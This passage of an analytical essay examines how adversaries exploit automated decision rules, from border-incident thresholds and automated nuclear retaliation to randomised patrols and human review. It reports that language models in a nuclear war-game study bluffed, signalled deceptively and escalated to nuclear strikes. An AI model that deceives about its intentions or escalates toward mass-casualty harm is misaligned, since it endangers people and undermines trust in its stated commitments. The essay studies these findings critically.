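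The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, and the first use of a nuclear weapon against the enemy scored 450. The state that took the more aggressive action usually gained ground, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

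Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the state with more territory would win. These are the results of the 18 games between different models:

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) | All games (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

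In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its actions averaged 78 on Payne's scale, against more than 180 for each of the other models. It often warned that it would respond if its opponent went further, but its responses were mild. In one game, Claude described it as a systematic bluffer whose credibility was "shattered". *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, explains that opponents learned to trust GPT-5.2's passivity and escalated safely beyond the point where it would follow.

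GPT-5.2's opponents made the same prediction in the deadline games, but there it was wrong. In one 12-turn game, Claude was almost 4 points ahead on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

Another game lasted until turn 19 of 20. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had threatened a nuclear strike but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini noted this mismatch and predicted another conventional attack. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose to launch several nuclear strikes, which one of the simulation's random accidents then escalated to all-out nuclear war.

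Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to lull its opponents, though the difference hardly matters to them. The model's stated reason for the strikes was that it was losing and running out of time, which would explain the change without any deception.

An owner can learn from the open-ended games that dependable restraint gives a rival room to advance. But the rival can't count on that restraint, because the deadline games show that it may depend on circumstances that haven't come up yet. By Chausov's measure, Gemini's plan was enormously risky, since it worked well if GPT-5.2 stayed passive but ended in annihilation otherwise.

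Restraint did not cause this harm when both sides showed it. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. A game between two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7.

Being unpredictable didn't bring success either. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it lost two-thirds of its games. Claude did better with more selective deception. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see the record of earlier turns and still failed to adjust.

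### How much of the result came from the game

GPT-5.2's win rates of 0% in open-ended games and 75% in games with a deadline come from only four and eight games. If its six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Its opponents also differed, with three of the four open-ended games against Claude, the strongest player, and five of the eight deadline games against Gemini, the weakest. The difference in opponents can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline.

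The deadline may not have caused the change by itself, because Payne's scenarios with deadlines also raised the stakes. In one, he told the models that hesitating meant annihilation, and in another, that defeat would destroy their political system and "all options must be considered." He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

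The rules also penalized restraint. A state gained ground by being more aggressive than its opponent, and deaths didn't affect the final score. Under Payne's scoring, avoiding nuclear war by giving up a border province would count as a loss, even though a government might consider it a success.

Accidents also affected the outcomes. Every action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended, and 86% of games had at least one such accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

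Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, that such abstract games offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. He ran hundreds of simulations with more detailed scenarios, military doctrine and lessons from exercises with people. Nuclear use usually stayed limited. It tended to begin when a state was about to lose a conventional war, which is at least consistent with GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline.

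The companies have since replaced all three models, so the specific behaviour of those models is now of little use to anyone planning for a real crisis. The more lasting finding is that a model's behaviour in calm conditions didn't show how it would behave when it was about to lose.

### The tenth incident comes from State C

Provocation becomes more dangerous when a third party can do it. Suppose State C would benefit from a conflict between State A and State B. It dresses a few men in State B's uniforms and sends them across State A's border. State A's software counts this as State B's tenth incident of the week and puts State A's forces on alert against State B. State B knows it caused only nine incidents, so it may conclude that State A is looking for an excuse to attack.

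State B's own exploitation of the rule makes this easier. In a normal week with six incidents, State C would have to stage four more, at a cost of 8. If State B routinely stops at nine, State C needs to stage only one, at a cost of 2. State B could protect itself by stopping at seven or eight. The possibility of interference therefore deters State B somewhat more than the rule alone, but interference also causes State A to issue alerts against the wrong country.

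Cold War strategists used the term *catalytic war* for a war that a third country starts between two others. Herman Kahn discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as one way a nuclear war might begin. The usual fear was that a small nuclear power would attack one superpower and let it blame the other. More recently, Vipin Narang has used "catalytic" for a different strategy, in which a weak nuclear state tries to draw a powerful patron into a crisis on its side, and the patron knows who is asking for help.

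Soviet theorists also considered how a third party could control a conflict between two others. Thomas cites an American analysis of their writings that lists this as a form of reflexive control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, warn that a state or group might hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies. Neither work describes an actual case.

Governments have tried cruder forms of this manipulation. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had agents plant bombs at American and British-owned sites in Egypt, hoping that others would be blamed and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. The Egyptian police caught the agents, but an automated system might have responded to the bombings before the arrests.

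To resist this kind of provocation, State A has to establish who caused an incident as well as whether it happened. The useful evidence is whatever State B would leave behind and State C couldn't easily copy. In terms of probability, for some piece of evidence *E*,

odds of B against C after seeing *E* = odds before × (chance of *E* if B did it ÷ chance of *E* if C did it).

Suppose State A starts out 80% sure that State B is responsible. Finding State B's uniforms leaves it 80% sure, because State C would make sure to wear them, so they are about equally likely to be found whichever state was responsible. Radio traffic is more useful. Suppose State A picks up orders from State B's headquarters before 70% of State B's real crossings, and mistakenly thinks it has heard such orders before only 5% of State C's. Hearing orders this time would raise its confidence to 98%, while hearing nothing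 would lower it to 56%.

That reasoning requires intelligence that a simple incident counter doesn't have, and it can take far longer than a crisis allows. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted clues pointing to North Korean hackers. In October 2020, more than two and a half years later, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

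State B can exploit a strict standard of proof. If State A counts only the incidents that it can attribute to State B with 90% confidence, State C will find it harder to trigger an alert, but State B can avoid one by hiding its identity. Russia did this in 2014, when it sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea. State B could also blame State C for incidents that State B caused. A looser standard would make these tactics less effective but would let State C trigger an alert more easily.

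### Demands on a state that concedes

An adversary may be able to get what it wants with a threat alone, without staging anything. Suppose State A's software recommends conceding whenever State A would lose less by conceding than by fighting, and officials always follow its advice. As in the dispute over the valley, State A would lose 6 in a war and State B would lose 5. State B can demand something worth 5 to State A, get it, and make a similar demand the next year. After two concessions, State A has lost 10, more than it would have lost by fighting once. Each concession looked sensible because the software compared it with a war and didn't count the demands that would follow.

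State B may not even intend to fight. If the software takes threats at face value, a bluff is enough.

State A can discourage demands without refusing all of them. Let *d* be what State B gains if State A concedes, and let *r* be the chance that State A refuses. Assume that a refusal leads to war. State B then gains from making the demand only if

(1 − *r*) × *d* > *r* × 5, which means *r* < *d* ÷ (*d* + 5).

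State A must therefore refuse a demand worth 5 to State B slightly more than half of the time, and a demand worth 1 slightly more than one time in six. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", which makes a terrible outcome possible without making it certain. But State A has to know what the demand is worth to State B. If the true value is 10 instead of 5, State B will make the demand anyway, and about half of the time the two states will fight a war in which each loses more than it could have won.

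Payne's models were at the opposite extreme from software that concedes. They never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when they were losing badly. They made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. Some of those opponents might have de-escalated anyway, so the threats may have worked even less often than that. When both sides refuse to concede and neither believes the other's threats, more threats mostly lead to more escalation.

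### Automatic retaliation

A government can also bind itself by leaving retaliation to software. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once activated, the system used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not communicate with the country's leaders, it was designed to presume them dead and pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

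Such a system can deter only an adversary that knows about it, but that knowledge could also help someone trigger it. The two conditions for activating the bunker's authority were an explosion and a lost connection. A third country might have met both at once by detonating a nuclear bomb it had smuggled into Moscow, leaving the officer in the bunker as the last safeguard.

Errors could have a similar effect. On 26 September 1983, while RYAN was running and Soviet leaders were nervous, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Software programmed to retaliate whenever the warning system reported missiles would have done so in response to this false alarm.

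Automatic retaliation therefore makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents more attacks than it starts. Suppose it cuts the chance of an enemy attack from 2% a year to 1%. If the chance of a false launch, whether from a fault or a trick, is above 1% a year, the country is in more danger than before. Nobody has the data to estimate these numbers well. Tests can reveal some faults, but they won't show how hard State C will try to trick the system.

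Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO response. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders. They chose Russia partly because it hasn't made the kind of public commitment to human control that other nuclear powers have.

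| Participants | Did the automated threat seem more likely to lead to nuclear use? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Perhaps, but the difference could be chance |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, support for defying Russia fell by 9 points |

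In the first study, the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, so the automated threat failed to deter many respondents. The first version of that threat stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the second study because a real system might let someone override the computer. In that study, the effect on people's willingness to back down was less certain.

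The politicians' answers are harder to interpret because the politicians became less willing to defy Russia even though they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members of Parliament may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from a machine. The study didn't test either explanation. Because the sample was small, each politician read both versions, which may have made the difference between the versions more obvious.

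An imagined crisis can't show how a cabinet would behave in a real one. The experiment also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the rival that the system is switched on and nobody can stop it. In the scenario, participants learned this from their own intelligence services. A real cabinet would probably have to decide while its agencies were still arguing about whether it was true.

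In the first study, the automated system also raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by accident even if NATO stayed behind the red line, by more than 13 percentage points. That fear could make a target more willing to back down, but it could also make the target doubt that backing down would keep it safe, which would give it less reason to comply.

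## Defences: secrecy, randomness, better rules and human review

The simplest defence is to keep the policy secret. State B can't stop at the ninth incident, or stage the tenth, if it doesn't know that ten is the threshold.

Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out what is now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design and its users should lose nothing if the enemy captured the equipment. A modern cipher depends only on the secrecy of its *key*, a number that users can replace in seconds. The cipher's design could take years to replace, because it is built into every device and known to everyone who built it.

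State A could try to follow the principle by announcing that it counts border incidents and hiding only the threshold, but a threshold is much easier to work out than a cipher key. A common type of cipher has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an observer learns almost nothing from the encrypted messages about which one is in use. State A's threshold has perhaps a dozen plausible values, and an observer can rule some of them out after every alert and every busy week without one.

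Secrecy therefore delays manipulation, but the owner may not know when it has stopped working. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a company that lent money through mobile phones. A swindler studied its approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Secrecy also conflicts with the public's claim to know the rules. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. Someone who doesn't know the income limit for a benefit can't tell whether to apply, or whether the office has made a mistake. State B has no similar claim to know State A's alert rule.

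An algorithm's owner can often publish the rules and hide only what a cheat would need. A tax office can publish the whole tax code but not the list of returns it will audit this year. If the list leaks, the office can draw up another.

### A threshold drawn by lot

A randomised policy fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, because the owner can publish everything except the result of the draw. Suppose State A draws its threshold every Monday from the numbers 8 to 12, all equally likely, and State B knows this. As before, an ordinary week has six incidents, and State B gains 10 from an alert and loses 2 for each incident it stages.

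| Incidents that week | Cost of staging the extra ones | Chance of an alert | Average value of the alert | State B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 20% | 2 | −2 |
| 9 | 6 | 40% | 4 | −2 |
| 10 | 8 | 60% | 6 | −2 |
| 11 | 10 | 80% | 8 | −2 |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 10 | −2 |

State B loses by every provocation, though the average threshold is still ten and a fixed threshold of ten let it gain 2.

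The draw also affects a State B that wants to avoid an alert. With the fixed threshold, it cancelled three of its twelve planned incursions for a net gain of 4. Now each cancellation loses it 2 and lowers the chance of an alert by 20 percentage points, which is also worth 2. This removes State B's gain from cancelling, but also its reason for restraint. State A will also sometimes stay at normal readiness in a week with eleven incidents.

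### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using randomised schedules in August 2007. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could have observed a regular schedule and planned around it. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the software they built to produce the schedules. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) randomly selected the locations of vehicle checkpoints and, from November 2007, the terminals that dog teams patrolled.

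ARMOR treats the problem as a commitment game in which the police are the leader. With two checkpoints and five roads, for example, they can choose from ten pairs of roads. Airport safety experts helped the researchers estimate how much harm an attack on each target would do, based on the number of lives at risk. Since nobody knew who might attack, the model includes several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. ARMOR sets the odds of choosing each pair to give the police the best average result if every type of attacker knew those odds and responded to them, then uses the odds to draw the schedule.

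Officers could override the schedule, but ARMOR warned them if they kept choosing an option that should be rare or ruling out one that should be common. In the guarding game, the harm from overrides depends on whether the attacker can predict them. If officers override the draw and send the patrol to the depot on a random tenth of nights, the defender's average loss rises only from 2 to 2.1. If they do it every Sunday, the attacker can strike the bridge on Sundays and take 3.

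The evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer is thin. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that police noticed a significant increase in seizures of guns and drugs after it was introduced, but give no figures. More seizures could mean better-placed checkpoints, more diligent officers or more smuggling. Terrorist attacks on airports are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked, quoted the airport's police chief calling the six-month trial very successful, and the police went on using ARMOR for ten years. The chief's praise and the long use suggest the police found ARMOR practical, but they don't measure how many attackers it deterred.

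Other agencies, including the US Coast Guard, adopted related systems. The Coast Guard's data showed that its patrols became less predictable, and it reported more illicit activity in port with the same resources, presumably because it was detecting more. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes field evaluation of such systems as a major unsolved problem until a trial on the Los Angeles rail network.

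That trial tested patrols against fare dodgers, who are common enough to count. The first version failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then couldn't follow their schedules. The researchers rebuilt the system to update officers' instructions after an interruption. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using it caught significantly more fare dodgers than those using the existing method, according to Perrault and colleagues. This is the best field evidence of the group, though it tested the whole system and not randomness alone.

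### When the adversary can see the draw or repeat it

ARMOR's model assumes that an attacker knows how likely each road is to have a checkpoint, but not which roads have been chosen. But once officers set up a checkpoint, anyone can see it. If it stays in place for three hours, an accomplice can drive past in the first ten minutes and phone the attacker with the name of a clear road. The random choice then protects the airport only against attackers who have to choose a road before the checkpoint appears. Moving checkpoints more often would make the accomplice's report go out of date sooner, but officers would spend more of their shift moving.

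An adversary who can easily try again can beat a randomised rule without predicting its result. Suppose software randomly accepts half of forged applications, and rejected applicants can reapply freely. A forger who is willing to apply five times has a 97% chance of being accepted at least once. The software's owner has to make each attempt expensive or difficult, or keep the first result for the same applicant for a long time.

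*Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes a way to hold a random draw in public without revealing the result too early. A visitor to a stadium steps on a mat connected to a random number generator, and staff search the visitor if the number matches one posted for the day. Everyone in the queue can see that the choice is random, but visitors don't learn their own result until they are at the gate. None of the experts consulted had used such a device. One security director reported that limited experience with randomisation seemed to have led to unintentional profiling. That could easily happen if guards try to pick people at random themselves, since they may unknowingly choose those who look suspicious to them.

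### Why courts can't toss coins

Random treatment is much harder to defend when the decision is about what someone is owed. If a coin toss decides which of two people in identical circumstances gets a disability benefit, officials can't give the other person a reason for the refusal. Most legal systems expect courts and public offices to treat like cases alike and to explain their decisions. Even an applicant who accepts that randomness discourages fraud could fairly object to losing a benefit so that someone else is deterred.

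Chance is easier to justify for deciding whom to check. Suppose a false claim gains 1,000 and the penalty for being caught is 4,000. If the office audits a fraction *q* of claims and every audit detects fraud, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − *q*) × 1,000 > *q* × 4,000, which means *q* < 20%.

Auditing slightly more than one claim in five therefore makes cheating unprofitable, while an honest claimant loses some time but keeps the benefit. With a heavier penalty, the office could do fewer audits, but it would also punish honest mistakes more harshly when it mistook them for fraud.

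Many courts assign cases to judges at random for a similar reason. Litigants can't choose a sympathetic judge, but the judge still has to decide each case on its merits.

### Raising the pass mark

An owner who knows how people will respond to a rule can allow for their response when setting it. In the pass-mark example from the strategic classification model, passing was worth 3 and each extra point cost 1, so 200 people with real scores of 8 or 9 raised their scores to the pass mark of 10. The owner can exclude them by raising the mark to 13. Someone with a real score of 10 would then gain nothing by reaching it, so a mark slightly below 13, such as 12.9, works better.

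| Real score | Cost of reaching 12.9 | Gain from passing, minus the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.9 | −0.9 | Fails |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.1 | Passes |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.1 | Passes |
| 12 | 0.9 | 2.1 | Passes |

With 100 people at each whole score from 1 to 12, the right 300 now pass. But they spend a total of 570 on points that make nobody more deserving, which is almost two-thirds of the 900 that passing is worth to them. With the old mark they spent nothing. An applicant with a real score of 12 who thinks buying points is dishonest now fails.

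The higher mark also assumes that everyone pays the same price per point. If a rich applicant with a real score of 7 pays only 0.5 per point, reaching 12.9 costs 2.95, and the applicant passes. If a poor applicant with a real score of 11 pays 2 per point, reaching 12.9 costs 3.8, and the applicant fails. No single pass mark can correct both errors.

### Paying people to fool an app in Nairobi

A better rule would rely less on inputs that people can easily change, but its owner would first have to measure how easily they can change each one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls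 made and texts received.

In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could learn how phone use related to income, intelligence and other characteristics. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate the manipulation costs. Sending more texts, for example, was much easier than making more calls.

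The model behind the estimates is short. Suppose a rule pays *β* for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by *d* units costs ½*cd*². A person then chooses the *d* that makes

*βd* − ½*cd*²

as large as possible, which is *d* = *β*/*c*. The estimated *c* was about 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, measured in cents. A standard rule for predicting income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. According to the model, a typical participant who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts but make only one more call.

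People in the top tenth for manipulation ability found it at least twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as people in the bottom tenth. A high score might therefore reflect skill at gaming the app instead of a high income, and the owner can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score. The researchers' *strategy-robust* rule instead gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. For income, it cut the penalty per text from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, added a small penalty for evening texts, and kept most of the weight on calls.

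In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly varied the characteristic, the rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Participants who could see it also got a calculator that showed how each behaviour would change their payment. The table gives the typical error in payments across all characteristics, calculated so that large errors count for more.

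| Rule | Weeks without incentives | Participants couldn't see the rule | Participants could see the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the strategy-robust version had an 11% smaller error than the standard one. For income alone the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a visible strategy-robust one would raise the error by only 9.3%, so the strategy-robust design removed about 59% of the error added by showing people the rule, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

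The experiment also provides rare data on how well secrecy works. When people knew only the characteristic the app was looking for, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the wrong direction, whereas about 75% were in the right direction when they saw the rule. But participants had little time to work out a hidden rule, unlike the swindler with 30 SIM cards.

Björkegren and colleagues found that phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly. Even when nobody manipulated it, the standard rule's error was almost as large as the average payment. The stakes were small, and the rules used at most three behaviours so that people could understand them on a phone screen. The results show that rules that anticipate manipulation can work on real people, but the percentages may not hold for a large lender or a welfare office.

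The method would be hard to use against a state, because State A can't pay State B random amounts for border incidents to see how it responds. When the researchers instead asked 171 people to guess the costs of changing phone behaviours, the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, rules based on those guesses did much better in simulations for one of two characteristics and about equally well for the other. Ehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, propose training a model against every opponent whose motives seem plausible instead of against the worst imaginable one. Their experiments suggest that even rough knowledge of an opponent's motives can help.

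### Retraining, and learning with caution

Many companies respond to manipulation by retraining their model on recent data, but people can go on manipulating each new version indefinitely. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule that relied on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. The first rule gave that behaviour a heavy weight, people manipulated it, and the average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200. Retraining moved the weight to the other two behaviours, which people then manipulated, and the error was about 1,490. The next retraining produced a rule close to the original, with an error of about 4,210.

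After 1,000 rounds, the rule was still switching back and forth. Each version looked accurate on the previous round's data. A strategy-robust rule had an error of 7.27 on unmanipulated data, compared with 0.25 for the standard rule, but its error fell to 6.86 once people responded to it. The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the problem can get. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did about as well as the robust rule after four rounds and then got worse, though only slightly for income.

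KataGo's developers had a similar experience, since practising against known attacks didn't protect it from new ones.

A defender who learns an opponent's preferences can decide in advance how far to trust what it learns. In Gan and colleagues' two-target example, an attacker valued A at 3 and B at 1 but pretended to value both at 1. The defender responded by guarding each target half of the time, which doubled the attacker's gain to 1.5. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a plan that sets a guarding schedule for every set of preferences the attacker might display.

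In their example, a defender who seems to face the 1-and-1 attacker guards A 50% of the time but B only 49%. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would strike B, so an impostor has to strike B too or reveal the lie. Striking B gains the impostor only about 0.5.

The defender also needs a plan for the truthful attacker. Suppose the attacker either values A at 3 or values both targets equally. When the attacker seems to value A at 3, the defender guards A 74% of the time and B 26%. A truthful attacker then strikes A and gains 0.78, which is more than it would gain by lying. The defender loses 0.26 on average, roughly half of what it lost to the liar. However, it loses 0.51 instead of 0.50 if the attacker really does value both targets equally.

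With more possible types, the defender has to block many lies at once. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best plan by their measure of quality, and a rougher one that works even when the defender has no list of types. The rougher method has the defender respond somewhat imprecisely to what it learns, which gives a liar less control over the result. Both methods reduced the defender's losses significantly in randomly generated games. But they rely on the attacker continuing to behave like the type it pretends to be, and an attacker planning a single devastating strike could stop pretending when it strikes.

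### Rules that ask states what they want

Some rules take reports of preferences as their input. Suppose three states have agreed to let software set the width of a demilitarised zone between them. Their ideal widths are 2, 5 and 8 kilometres, and each state prefers a width closer to its ideal. If the software takes the mean of their reports and everyone is honest, the zone will be 5 kilometres wide. But the third state can report 17, and the mean becomes

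(2 + 5 + 17) ÷ 3 = 8.

The third state gets exactly what it wants, so the others have reason to exaggerate too. If reports must lie between 0 and 20, the first two states will report 0 and the third will report 20. None of them can then gain by changing only its own report. The zone will be about 6.7 kilometres wide, and the reports will no longer show what each state wants.

A better formula can't solve this problem in general. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which covers deterministic rules that select one outcome based on each participant's ranking of the possible outcomes. If at least three outcomes can win and participants may rank them in any order, the only such rule under which nobody can ever gain by lying is a dictatorship, which always selects one fixed participant's favourite.

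A rule can avoid the theorem's result if one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. A rule that uses chance can draw one participant at random and adopt that participant's favourite outcome, though states are unlikely to settle a border this way. Under such a rule, lying can't help anyone, and it can hurt a liar who is drawn.

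The demilitarised zone is an exception because the states can't rank widths in any order they like. Each state has one ideal width and likes other widths less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The software can then use the *median*, the middle report. With honest reports of 2, 5 and 8, the median is 5. If the third state reports 17, or 1,000, the median is still 5. It can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the zone narrower and further from its ideal of 8. Likewise, the first state can only widen the zone, and the second already has the width it wants.

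The median has drawbacks. It ignores how strongly each state feels, so a state that faces ruin if the zone is narrower than 8 kilometres has no more influence than one with a mild preference. The result also depends on who participates. If the third state gets two client states admitted and all three report 8, the reports are 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8, and the median is 8. The third state could also bribe the second to report 8. The argument for the median fails if preferences aren't single-peaked, as when a state would accept either no zone or a very wide one but nothing in between.

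### Checking the inputs

The median rule makes lying about preferences useless, but an algorithm that relies on facts has to check them. *Authentication* confirms who sent a report and that nobody has changed it on the way. A border post's device might combine each report with a secret key to produce a short code, which State A's software checks before counting the incident. Even if State B knows exactly how the method works, it cannot produce a valid code without the key. Each report also needs a timestamp or serial number, or State B could record one genuine report and send it ten times.

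As the falsified interviews in Colombia showed, authentication doesn't help when the authorised sender is lying or its sensor has been fooled. The owner then needs another source of evidence. Suppose three sensors each detect 90% of real crossings and each raise a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights. If the software requires two of them to agree and their errors are independent, it will detect

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97%

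of real crossings and raise a false alarm on only about 0.7% of quiet nights. One sensor that State B controls can't trigger an alarm alone.

It is difficult to make the sources of evidence independent. Three cameras running the same image model may all misjudge the same camouflage, so the extra cameras would add little protection. A camera, a ground vibration sensor and a patrol's report would be harder to fool together. Even independent sources would not help against real incidents that State B stages to provoke an alert.

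### Smaller and slower responses

State A can discourage real provocations by changing how much State B gains from each incident. Under the ten-incident rule, the ninth incident gets State B nothing and the tenth gets it a full alert. Suppose State A instead raises its readiness in ten equal steps, one for each incident from the seventh to the sixteenth. If State B values a full alert at 10 and loses 2 by staging an incident, each extra incident gains it only 1, so it stages none.

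This gradual rule is worse at restraining a State B that wants to avoid an alert. If State B cancelled one of its twelve incursions, it would lose 2 and gain only 1 from lowering State A's readiness by one step, so it carries out all twelve. State A again has to decide which danger worries it more.

Graduated responses also suit weak evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of being right, as with the invented system that watched for twenty signs of war, and preparing would prevent a loss of 100 if the danger were real. Preparing is then worth 2 on average. Cancelling leave at a cost of 1 makes sense, but mobilising the army at a cost of 20 does not, unless further evidence arrives. State A can also restore leave without much embarrassment if the alarm turns out to be false.

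A delay gives that evidence time to arrive. It can also defeat an adversary who can manipulate an input only briefly, like the attacker who borrowed votes at Beanstalk. But waiting can be dangerous, which is why Beanstalk had an emergency procedure. A border force has the same problem, because a one-day wait before every alert in State A would give State B a day to move.

### Will the reviewer notice?

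Owners often promise that a person will check the software's decisions before anything drastic happens. This can be valuable, as when Stanislav Petrov refused to believe a false missile warning in 1983. But other operators have accepted faulty advice. In 2003, failures in the US Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because operators routinely relied on the automated settings.

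*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on software more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on software's advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.

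The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was wrong about as often as right, so the adviser probably disagreed with participants about half of the time. If they switched only when it disagreed, they switched in nearly half of those rounds.

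People who knew little about AI were slightly wary of it. After accounting for other differences, the chance of changing an answer to follow an algorithm's advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched less often than those who got none right. A government might therefore reduce automation bias by training its reviewers in how AI fails and in the task they review, though the experiment only compared people with different levels of knowledge and skill and didn't train anyone.

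The advice was often right, so these switching rates measure reliance more than error. The participants were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the task was simple enough for the public to stand in for junior military staff, but they recommend studying people who do such work. No adversary chose the pictures. A real one would look for cases in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the reviewer has little other information.

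Reviewers also need time. If software flags 1,000 cases a day for one official who works eight hours, the official has about 29 seconds for each. And if State B stops at nine incidents to avoid an alert, someone who reviews only alerts will never see its case. The owner can have reviewers check a random sample of the cases that the software did not flag, and can mix in cases with known answers to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Some airports test baggage inspectors this way by occasionally showing fake images of weapons on their screens.

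### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge doesn't cover other military decisions.

The pledge also doesn't define control. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might satisfy it, and so might a leader who only has the authority to switch the system off. The pledge doesn't specify how much time the officer must have or what independent evidence they must see.

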